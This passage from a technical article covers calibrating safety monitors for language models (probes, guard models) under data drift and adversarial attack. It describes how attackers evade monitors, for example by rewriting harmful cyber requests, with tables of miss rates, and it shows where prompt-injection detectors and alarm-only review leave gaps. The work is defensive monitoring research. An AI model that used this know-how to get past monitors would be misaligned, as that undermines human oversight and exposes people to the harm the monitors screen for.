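In the running example, random samples of that size would probably contain no harmful sessions, and the number of harmful cases limits how precise the estimate can be. With ten harmful cases, the 95% range for the base rate runs from about half the estimate to nearly twice the estimate. With 100, it runs from about 20% below the estimate to about 20% above. Estimating the slope takes more cases, including benign sessions with high scores.

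Unlabelled data can replace some of these labels, but the gains are modest. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, resampled test data so that only the class frequencies changed, the ideal case for a base-rate correction. They tested Jev, a commercial model that gives a probability for each option in a list. Correcting for the new frequencies, estimated with EM, lowered its ECE by 2.7 percentage points on financial sentiment and 1.8 points on hate speech, with no clear effect on the other three datasets. Recalibrating on labelled data lowered ECE much further.

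### Reweighting the calibration set

If the mix of traffic has changed but each kind of session is as risky as before, the operator can reuse the old labels. Importance weighting gives each calibration session the weight

weight(x) = density of x in current traffic / density of x in the calibration set,

and then refits the map using those weights. To estimate the weights, the operator can train a classifier to distinguish old calibration sessions from current unlabelled ones. With equal numbers of each, the weight is the classifier's odds that a session is current.

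Suppose long sessions make up 1% of a calibration set of 10,000 sessions but 20% of current traffic. Each long session gets a weight of 20 and every other session a weight of about 0.81. The weighted set matches the current share of long sessions, but its estimates are only about as precise as those from 2,150 equally weighted sessions, because 100 long sessions now represent a fifth of the traffic.

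*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models used as judges, gives the two conditions for this method. A given input must have the same chance of each label in the old and new data, and the old data must cover every kind of input found in the new data. A new definition of harm breaks the first condition, and a customer with an entirely new kind of work breaks the second. If new legitimate uses caused the rise in benign scores and the calibration set has no examples of them, the operator has to label some. The paper also warns that a failed correction doesn't prove the labels have changed, since the estimated weights may be wrong.

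### Realigning activations

After a model update, the operator can map the new activations back to the old ones without any labels. Duan tested this as part of a series of repairs, ordered from cheapest to most expensive. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Run the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and store both sets of activations, x and x′.
2. Fit a matrix A that makes Ax′ as close as possible to x.
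3. Keep the old probe and score new sessions with w·(Ax′) + b.
4. Test the AUROC. If it is still too low, try score calibration, then a small classifier trained on a few labels, then full retraining.

One map works for every probe that reads the same layer of the same model. The operator can also avoid slowing the monitor by calculating the new weights Aᵀw once and using them directly, because w·(Ax′) equals (Aᵀw)·x′.

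Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered at least half the lost AUROC or brought it above 0.70. Of 216 cases, 105 needed no repair and realignment fixed the other 111. Those 111 were 51 of the 54 cases for probes that detect personal information, 27 for harmfulness, 24 for high stakes and 9 for refusal. The criterion is lenient, but the typical recovery was nearly complete. The personal-information probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC, and realignment brought them back to about 0.86, the same as before the updates. Two controls, random rotations and maps fitted on mismatched pairs of prompts, made the probes much worse, so the gains depended on matching the same prompt across models. No case reached the later steps, so the experiment doesn't show when those repairs are needed.

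These results concern ranking, and realignment doesn't reliably restore the old threshold. Shire and Kim point out that Duan doesn't specify how to fit the map, and they tried two methods. Ridge regression penalises large entries in A, while the orthogonal Procrustes method allows only rotations and reflections. The FPR at the old threshold was off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests with ridge regression and in 13 with Procrustes. The probes in these tests had already lost little AUROC before realignment, so there was almost no ranking performance to restore.

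Shrinkage could explain some of these errors, because a penalty on A tends to narrow the spread of the mapped scores. If every score in the running example shrank by 10%, the AUROC would stay the same, but false alarms at the 3.15 threshold would fall from 810 to about 230 and detection from 80 to 69. After realignment, the operator should therefore set a new threshold and check the map.

Another approach is to build probes that are less sensitive to model updates. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes each activation by its relation to a fixed set of reference inputs, called anchors, instead of by its raw values. Anchors also helped with some changes in data when the model stayed the same. Probes trained on one set of mathematics problems and tested on another had an AUROC of 0.753 with anchors and 0.630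 without. For probes that detect unsafe content, anchors made almost no difference, with averages of 0.779 and 0.783.

### Retraining the probe

Retraining the probe on current labelled data takes more resources than any other repair. Hayes and colleagues give a rule for their own classifier that applies equally well here. Refitting the map is enough if the probabilities are off but the ranking still works, while retraining is needed if the ranking has deteriorated too.

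Retraining is most clearly needed when new kinds of attack appear. *VX-One* (2026) tested network traffic classifiers on a day of attacks that included port scans, a type missing from the training data. The AUROC was only 0.56, and no map that preserved the order of the scores could bring the error rate below about 26%. The paper concludes that no correction of the old probabilities can account for a new kind of attack without fresh labels. Regular retraining improved the ranking but not the calibration, so a retrained probe also needs a new map.

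### Conformal methods when the data change

The false-alarm guarantees described earlier, including those in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, assume that calibration and deployment data come from the same distribution. Two extensions of conformal prediction relax this assumption.

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues introduced weighted conformal prediction in 2019. It uses the importance weights described above, calculated for benign sessions. A new session with score s and weight v gets the p-value

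p = (total weight of benign calibration sessions scoring at least s, plus v) / (total weight of all of them, plus v).

Raising an alarm when p is at most α keeps the average FPR at or below α if the weights are exactly right and benign sessions of the same kind still score the same way. If the weights are estimated, the guarantee is only approximate. Thin coverage can also make some sessions impossible to flag. In the example with long sessions, the weights add up to about 10,000, so a long session's p-value is at least 20/10,020, or about 0.2%. With α set to 0.1%, the monitor could never flag a long session, however high its score.

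Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, doesn't need weights or a model of the change. It adjusts its target error level after each outcome. A simpler variant adjusts the threshold directly:

new threshold = old threshold + η·(e − α),

where e is 1 if the session caused a false alarm and 0 otherwise, and η is the step size. A false alarm raises the threshold, and every other session lowers it slightly. Adding up the changes over n sessions gives

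average false-alarm rate − α = (final threshold − first threshold)/(η·n).

If the threshold stays within a range of width R, the average false-alarm rate over n sessions differs from the budget by at most R/(η·n), where η is the step size, however the data change. With a range of 10 and a step size of 0.1, a million sessions are enough to bring the average within 0.01 percentage points of the budget. Only the alarms need review, because a session without an alarm can't be a false alarm.

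This guarantee covers only the long-run average. A monitor could meet it by flagging far too many sessions one week and none the next. The guarantee also doesn't keep the detection rate from falling. If the operator in the running example kept the original budget of 0.081%, the threshold would settle near 4.15 after the benign scores rose, and the monitor would catch 44 harmful sessions.

Late labels can do much more damage. Suppose reviews took a week and the operator updated the threshold only when the results came in. The monitor would raise about 110,000 false alarms before the first correction. If the operator then applied every delayed update with a step size of 0.1, the threshold would rise by more than 10,000 units and take about four months to come back down. The average false-alarm rate would eventually return to its target, but only because the monitor had stopped raising alarms.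 An operator with delayed labels needs a much smaller step and a cap on the threshold.

Adaptive methods can limit missed harm in the same way, but each update requires knowing whether a harmful session got through. Random samples contain too few harmful sessions to track changes in attacks.

Repeated recalibration weakens the ordinary guarantees too. Gao notes that the guarantee for a certified threshold doesn't cover a series of redeployments. If each monthly threshold has an independent 5% chance of exceeding the budget, there is a 46% chance that at least one will exceed it within a year. The operator can divide the 5% among the twelve thresholds, as when choosing among several probes, but each recalibration then needs at least about 5,480 benign sessions for a 0.1% budget.

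### Why reviewing only alarms is not enough

Many services label only the sessions that raise an alarm, because reviewers are already looking at them. In the running example, those labels would include the 80 harmful sessions that the monitor caught but not the 20 it missed, so the measured detection rate would be 100% instead of 80%. It would stay at 100% even if attackers found a method that always scored below 3.15.

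The labels can still give accurate probabilities above the threshold if reviewers see all the alarms or a random sample of them. Below the threshold, the map is pure extrapolation. Treating unreviewed sessions as benign is worse, because the map is then fitted as if sessions just below the threshold were never harmful.

This can also keep the threshold too high. Suppose the operator raises it to 4.04 after new customers push benign scores up, and those customers then leave, so the scores return to normal. The correct threshold is 3.15 again, but reviewers no longer see sessions that score between 3.15 and 4.04. The monitor keeps missing about 31 harmful sessions a day that it used to catch, and reviewers can't tell from their data.

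The solution is to review some sessions below the threshold, chosen at random with known probabilities. Reviewing a tenth of the sessions between 3.15 and 4.04 would take about 80 labels a day and find about three harmful sessions. After ten days, the operator would know that nearly 4% of the sessions in this range were harmful, well above the 1% cut. The operator also needs a smaller sample from the lowest scores, since an attack that the probe doesn't recognise could score anywhere. Reports from users and outside investigators can reveal such attacks sooner. The operator can add these cases to the probe's training data but shouldn't use them to estimate the base rate, because they aren't a random sample.

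## Whether calibration survives adversarial inputs

The repairs in the previous section work best when traffic changes for reasons unrelated to the monitor, but attackers may change their inputs specifically to evade it. With enough attempts or enough knowledge of the monitor, they can often lower an input's score while keeping the harmful request intact.

Adversarial inputs undermine calibration because whether a probability is calibrated depends on the population of sessions as well as on the score. Attackers choose what they send, so their sessions may differ from those in the operator's calibration set. After ordinary drift, new labels usually describe next month's traffic reasonably well, but attackers may change their inputs again as soon as a new map from scores to probabilities starts to stop them.

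### Lower harmful scores in the running example

Suppose attackers lower the mean score of harmful sessions from 4 to 2, while benign scores stay the same. The old map still gives log-odds of 4s − 17.21, but the correct log-odds are now

2s − 2 − 9.21 = 2s − 11.21.

| Score | Probability from the old map | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 74,000 |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.07% |
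| 3 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 4.30 | 50% | 7% |
| 5 | 94% | 23% |

At a score of 0, harm is about 400 times more likely than the map indicates, because many more harmful sessions now score that low. At high scores, the map overstates the risk, because few harmful sessions still score that high, and most sessions that do are unusual benign ones. These errors are in opposite directions, so changing the map's offset can't fix both.

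At the 3.15 threshold, the monitor catches about 12 of the 100 harmful sessions instead of 80, with the same 810 false alarms. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the day's loss is about 9,600 units, only slightly less than the 10,000 with no monitor. Refitting the map on unlimited labels would make the probabilities accurate again but reduce the loss by less than 1%.

The operator might not notice a successful attack. The AUROC would still be 0.92, and the ECE would be at most about 0.0001. The score-band audit described earlier, which labels 2,000 of the roughly 977,000 sessions below a score of 2, would probably mislead the operator further. Half of the harmful sessions would now be in that band, but the audit would have only a 10% chance of finding any of them. It would usually find none and estimate about 50 harmful sessions a day, which would make it appear that harm had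 fallen.

### Attacks made without feedback from the probe

Published tests differ in how much the attacker knew about the monitor. Alfano and colleagues tested the Iris probe on attacks by Shade, an automated red-teaming agent from the company Gray Swan. Shade had adapted its attacks to the language model Beam but received no feedback from the probe, which the researchers applied to recordings of the attacks afterwards.

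Shade made 15,507 attempts to elicit 88 harmful behaviours, and 1,282 of them (8.27%) succeeded. With its threshold set to flag at most 5% of benign traces, the probe flagged 1,171 of the successes before Beam began its answer and another 24 during the answer. That left 87 unflagged successes, or 0.56% of attempts. If the system could act only on alarms raised before the answer, the share would be 0.72%.

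The result looks less reassuring when counted by behaviour. Without the probe, Shade succeeded at least once on 77 of the 88 behaviours, and on 16 of those 77, at least one success got past the probe. If the successes had been spread evenly over the 77 behaviours and the probe had been equally likely to miss each one, about 50 behaviours would have had an unflagged success. The misses therefore seem to cluster in a few behaviours where the probe is weak, although an uneven spread of successes could explain part of this. An attacker who could see which attempts the probe flagged could search for those behaviours. Gray Swan also supplied some of the probe's training data, so its attacks may resemble that data more than another team's would.

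Probes can sometimes still work on unfamiliar wording. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, trained probes for chemical and biological misuse that require several stretches of text to look suspicious, not just one alarming word. On enciphered text, a probe's AUROC was only about 0.60 when the monitored model couldn't decode the cipher. After the model was fine-tuned to decode it, the same probe reached up to 0.989, compared with 0.999 on plain text. The probe apparently responded to the meaning the model had decoded.

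But these figures measure ranking, so they don't show whether a threshold or calibration map fitted on plain text would still be right for enciphered text. He and colleagues also note that their attackers were largely static and did not optimise against the probe.

### Attacks rewritten to get past a monitor

Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite harmful cyber requests to make them harder for a monitor to catch. Rewriting could also have removed the harm, so a second model compared the answers to the rewritten requests with those that a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the originals. An attack counted as a success only if it got past the monitor and the answer was at least as harmful as the answer to the original request.

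The table shows the share of attacks that several classifiers missed. The known jailbreaks are published techniques that the researchers applied to the plain attacks.

| Classifier | Plain attacks | Known jailbreaks | Rewritten attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Same design, with maximum pooling | 8.1% | 3.6% | 23.0% |
| Probe found by automated search | 9.7% | 11.3% | 27.6% |
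| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 8.7% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 16.0% | 10.6% | 33.9% |

The selected probe missed fewer of the known jailbreaks than of the plain attacks, possibly because the jailbreaks themselves look suspicious. A team that tested only published jailbreaks could therefore have concluded that the probe was robust. Its miss rate on the rewritten attacks was five times as high as on the plain ones. With 431 rewritten attacks in the test set, sampling error is about five percentage points either way. If the attack scores were normally distributed, this increase would mean that their average fell by about 1.2 standard deviations, a little over half the fall in the running example.

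The language models that read the text directly also missed more attacks after they were rewritten, so the weakness isn't specific to probes. One probe missed only 3.9% of the rewritten attacks, but it flagged 44% of long harmless prompts.

In an early version of the test, the attacker was told after each attempt only whether it had got past the monitor and whether the model had given a harmful answer. Over as many as ten attempts, it did no better with this feedback than with the same number of fresh first attempts, so the researchers limited it to one attempt per request. An automated search for better attacker instructions then raised the success rate from 20% to 26%. A person with more time and skill might do better. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

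Neither this study nor the Iris study reports how well calibrated the probe was on attacks. A higher miss rate at a fixed threshold implies that the scores have changed, but it doesn't show the correct probability for each score.

### Calibration of guard models

Researchers have measured calibration under attack more directly for guard models, which are language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. In 2024, *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* tested six guard models on jailbreak prompts and nine on the responses to them. Calibration was generally worse for the prompts, perhaps because jailbreaks change the prompt more than the response. WildGuard had the best F1 score on the prompts, 92.8%, but its ECE was 34.9%. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate.)

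Under the paper's definition of ECE, most of WildGuard's 34.9% must come from correct verdicts that it gave with too little confidence. Its F1 of 92.8% means that at most 13.4% of its verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the share of wrong verdicts. Jailbreaks can evidently make a classifier underconfident as well as overconfident.

Later work has produced better-calibrated guard models but has mostly not tested their calibration against attackers. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the strongest classifiers but had less reliable confidence estimates. The paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard, had the lowest average ECE, 0.0875, and made few mistakes with more than 90% confidence. These results come from standard safety benchmarks. *ProbGuard* (2026) estimates risk from the probabilities in the monitored model's output,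 and had a lower ECE and Brier score than competing methods on nearly all datasets. In a separate test it was the best defence against nearly all the jailbreaks, but that test doesn't show whether its probabilities stayed calibrated on them.

Biswas explains why an overall ECE can hide missed attacks. If m attacks among N cases get a probability near zero, they add at most m/N to the ECE. This is why the monitor in the running example had an ECE of 0.0001 even though it always output 0. One prompt-injection detector had an ECE of 0.062 on a mix of attacks and harmless documents, but 0.907 on the attacks alone.

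The second figure measures how far the probabilities given to attacks fall short of 100%, so it doesn't show miscalibration by itself. A calibrated monitor has to give low probabilities to harmful sessions that look benign. In the running example, the correct probabilities would score 0.61 on this measure before any attackers adapt. Similarly, the detectors were nearly certain when they missed attacks largely because their thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028, so any attack they missed had to score below 3%.

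Biswas prompted a language model to act as a detector and tested it on instructions hidden in documents to hijack a model's behaviour. It had an AUROC of 0.909 but missed 80.5% of the attacks. Its threshold had been set on ordinary prompts and flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents instead of the intended 1%. The operator could catch some of the missed attacks by resetting the threshold using only harmless documents. But the test used a fixed set of attacks, and a new threshold might not work for long against attackers who adapt to it.

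### Calibration sets that include attacks

One defence is to add known attacks to the calibration set, but the probability at each score then depends on how many attacks the operator adds. In the next table, a certain share of the running example's harmful sessions comes from attackers who have lowered their mean score to 2, while the rest still have a mean of 4.

| Share from adapted attackers | Probability of harm at a score of 0 | Probability of harm at a score of 4.30 | Harmful sessions caught |
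|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 30 million | 50% | 80 |
| 10% | 1 in 720,000 | 48% | 73 |
| 50% | 1 in 150,000 | 35% | 46 |
| 100% | 1 in 74,000 | 7% | 12 |

If only 10% of harmful sessions are adapted, the probability at a score of 4.30 hardly changes, but the probability at a score of 0 rises about fortyfold. Probabilities at low scores are therefore much more sensitive to the choice of mixture. The operator can't determine the right share from any dataset, since it depends on what attackers do after the monitor goes live. They would also have to guess how far the scores of future attacks will fall.

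Realistic attacks are also hard to collect. *Conf-Guard* (2026), a method for detecting jailbreaks spread over several messages, is designed for developers who can easily produce harmless conversations but have few malicious ones. Its conformal guarantee holds for a calibration set of any size, but only if new conversations are exchangeable with the calibration conversations, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information and a new case is no more likely than an old one to have an unusual score. Attackers who respond to the monitor break this condition.

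The operator can report results for each family of attacks and base decisions on the worst one, instead of choosing a mixture. For the selected Gemini probe, the simple average of the three miss rates in the earlier table is about 18%, but the highest is 42%. An operator who expects attackers to settle on the attacks that succeed should plan for the 42% rate.

When each attack family has few test examples, the worst family's miss rate can look too high by chance. If a probe missed 10% of attacks in each of 20 families and the operator tested 30 examples per family, the worst family would typically show a miss rate of about 20%. The operator should therefore retest the worst family on new examples. Even then, the result gives an upper limit on the miss rate only for known attacks.

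### Certified bounds on calibration error

A certified bound covers every attack of a specified size, including ones that nobody has tried. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) develops such bounds for image classifiers. It also shows that attacks can damage calibration without changing any predicted label. On the ImageNet benchmark, an attack that changed each pixel value by at most 2/255 of its range raised one classifier's calibration error from 3.7% to 47.2% without affecting its accuracy.

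To limit this damage, they used randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and combines the classifier's answers. For any change to the image up to a certain size R, smoothing can guarantee that the predicted class stays the same and that the confidence stays between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. R is an L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. The Brier score is then at its worst when every correct prediction has its lowest possible confidence and every wrong one its highest:

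worst Brier score = average of (1 − l)² for correct predictions and u² for wrong ones.

The worst ECE is harder to find, because a small change in confidence can move a prediction into another bin. Emde and colleagues search for the combination of confidences and bins that gives the largest ECE. The search may miss the true maximum, so they call the result an approximate certificate.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, the bound grows quickly with the size of the attack:

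| Largest change (L2 distance) | Best bound on calibration error | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10% | 83–86% |
| 0.20 | 27% | 74–78% |
| 0.50 | 41% | 56–59% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 35–38% |

Even the largest of these changes, spread evenly over an image, would alter each pixel value by less than 2% of its range. The bounds also cover only the images for which smoothing can guarantee the predicted class. An operator can learn little about the risk from a bound as loose as 47%.

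*CalCErt* (2026) bounds the miscalibration in each bin separately and works with existing classifiers without retraining. In tests on 11 medical imaging tasks, it gave usable bounds, again for perturbations of limited L2 size.

The same idea is easy to apply to a linear probe if an attacker can only change its activations slightly. When activations move from x to x′, the score changes by at most

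|w·x′ − w·x| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖x′ − x‖,

where ‖·‖ is the L2 length. If an operator could prove that no attack lowers a score by more than 2, the running example with a harmful mean of 2 would be the worst case, and the monitor would be certain to catch about 12 of 100 harmful sessions on average.

Such a limit is hard to prove for text. An image can change slightly in every pixel and still look the same, but words are discrete, and replacing one can change the activations a lot. Attackers can also rewrite the whole request, make it longer or spread it over several messages. There may then be no original text to measure the change from, or the activations of the two versions may not match up token by token. The rewritten attacks on Gemini kept their harmful purpose but not their wording, so a bound for small perturbations would not have covered them.

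### Robust conformal prediction

Ordinary conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, if the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases. According to *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Gendler and colleagues showed in 2022 that this guarantee fails under perturbations of limited L2 size, and restored it by combining randomised smoothing with a stricter threshold.

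Researchers have since found several ways to do this, with similar guarantees. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) defines a robust set as one that keeps its coverage for any input within a distance ε of the clean one. The method calculates how far an attack of that size could shift a score, then includes every label that the attack might have removed from the set. It limits the shift by using networks whose outputs can change only by a limited amount for a given change in input. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) uses software that proves limits on a network's outputs, while *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) needs only one noisy copy of each input.

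These methods become less useful as the allowed perturbation grows. *Probabilistically robust conformal prediction* (2023) notes that the smoothing method tends to produce large sets, which leave many labels possible. For a monitor, this corresponds to many false alarms. In the running example, a threshold of 2.72 misses 10% of unmodified harmful sessions and raises about 3,300 false alarms a day. To keep the miss rate at 10% against attacks that can lower any score by up to 2, the operator would have to lower the threshold to 0.72, which would raise the number of false alarms to about 236,000 a day.

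Like certified calibration, the guarantee covers only inputs close to some clean input, so it would suit a monitor for images or audio better than one for text that an attacker can write from scratch.

### Why calibration is still worth having

In the running example, attackers control at most 100 of a million sessions, so they can't change the scores of the 999,900 benign ones. The threshold of 3.15 still flags 0.081% of those, and a certified false-alarm limit remains valid as long as benign traffic stays the same. An attacker could swamp the reviewers with harmless sessions that score high, but the flood would be easy to see in the alarm count. Emde and colleagues describe a similar risk, in which an attacker disrupts a system's calibration so that its operator takes it offline.

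Many harmful users won't adapt, because they don't know about the monitor or lack the skill to get past it. The calibration map may be about right for these users. High scores remain strong evidence of harm. Even if every attacker has adapted, a score of 4.30 multiplies the odds of harm by about 740.

Evidence can also accumulate across an account's sessions. In the running example, suppose that scores are independent and an attacker's account has ten harmful sessions with the lower mean of 2. The average of ten scores exceeds 0.98 in only 0.1% of benign accounts, but in more than 99% of accounts like the attacker's. An attacker whose individual sessions usually go unnoticed could therefore be easy to detect from the account's average. Real scores within an account are correlated, and security professionals may have high averages for legitimate reasons, so the operator would have to set this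 threshold using real benign accounts. Attackers can also spread their sessions over many accounts.

The operator shouldn't accumulate this evidence with the old calibration map. If attackers have lowered their mean score to 2, each session that scores 2 multiplies the odds of harm by about 7. Under the old map, that score is equally typical of harmful and benign traffic, so even ten such sessions would leave the odds unchanged. A threshold on the account average avoids this problem because it depends only on how benign accounts score.

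### Why it may fail where it matters most

The people most able to lower their scores may also be able to do the most damage. Suppose only ten of the 100 harmful sessions come from adapted attackers, but each of those is 50 times as harmful as any of the others. The monitor still catches 73 of the 100 sessions, but it misses nine of the adapted ones and 18 of the others, so the adapted sessions account for about 96% of the harm it misses. Calibration gives every harmful session equal weight, so the probabilities can be accurate across the whole service and still be a poor guide to the most serious harm.

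A precise number can also lead an operator to stop checking sessions. The map gives a probability of 1 in 30 million at a score of 0, but this is an extrapolation, since nobody could label enough sessions at that score to test it. An attack that lowers scores would make the figure wrong. An operator who saw such a small figure and skipped further checks would have the least evidence of the error at the low scores attackers aim for.

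These objections apply most strongly to low scores. They give the operator less reason to abandon false-alarm limits or stop using high scores to prioritise reviews.

### What a low score can show

A low score means that a session doesn't resemble the harmful sessions used for calibration. This is usually enough reason not to interrupt the user, because nearly all sessions are benign and the operator can't closely check a million of them a day. However, a skilled attacker might also receive a low score.

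The difference matters when the operator has other evidence. Suppose the operator investigates an account and concludes that it has a 50% chance of being harmful, and one of its sessions then scores 0. Under the old map, that score divides the odds by about 3,000 and lowers the probability to 0.03%. If attackers have lowered their mean score to 2, the correct probability is 12%.

The operator can limit this error without knowing how an attack works. Suppose a fraction λ of harmful sessions have the same score distribution as benign ones. The density of harmful scores is then at least λ times the density of benign scores at every score, so no score can lower the odds of harm by more than a factor of 1/λ. If the operator thinks that one attacker in ten could manage this, a low score should never lower the odds by more than a factor of ten. In the investigation above, the probability would stay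 at 9% or more, and the operator would still have good reason to review the account.
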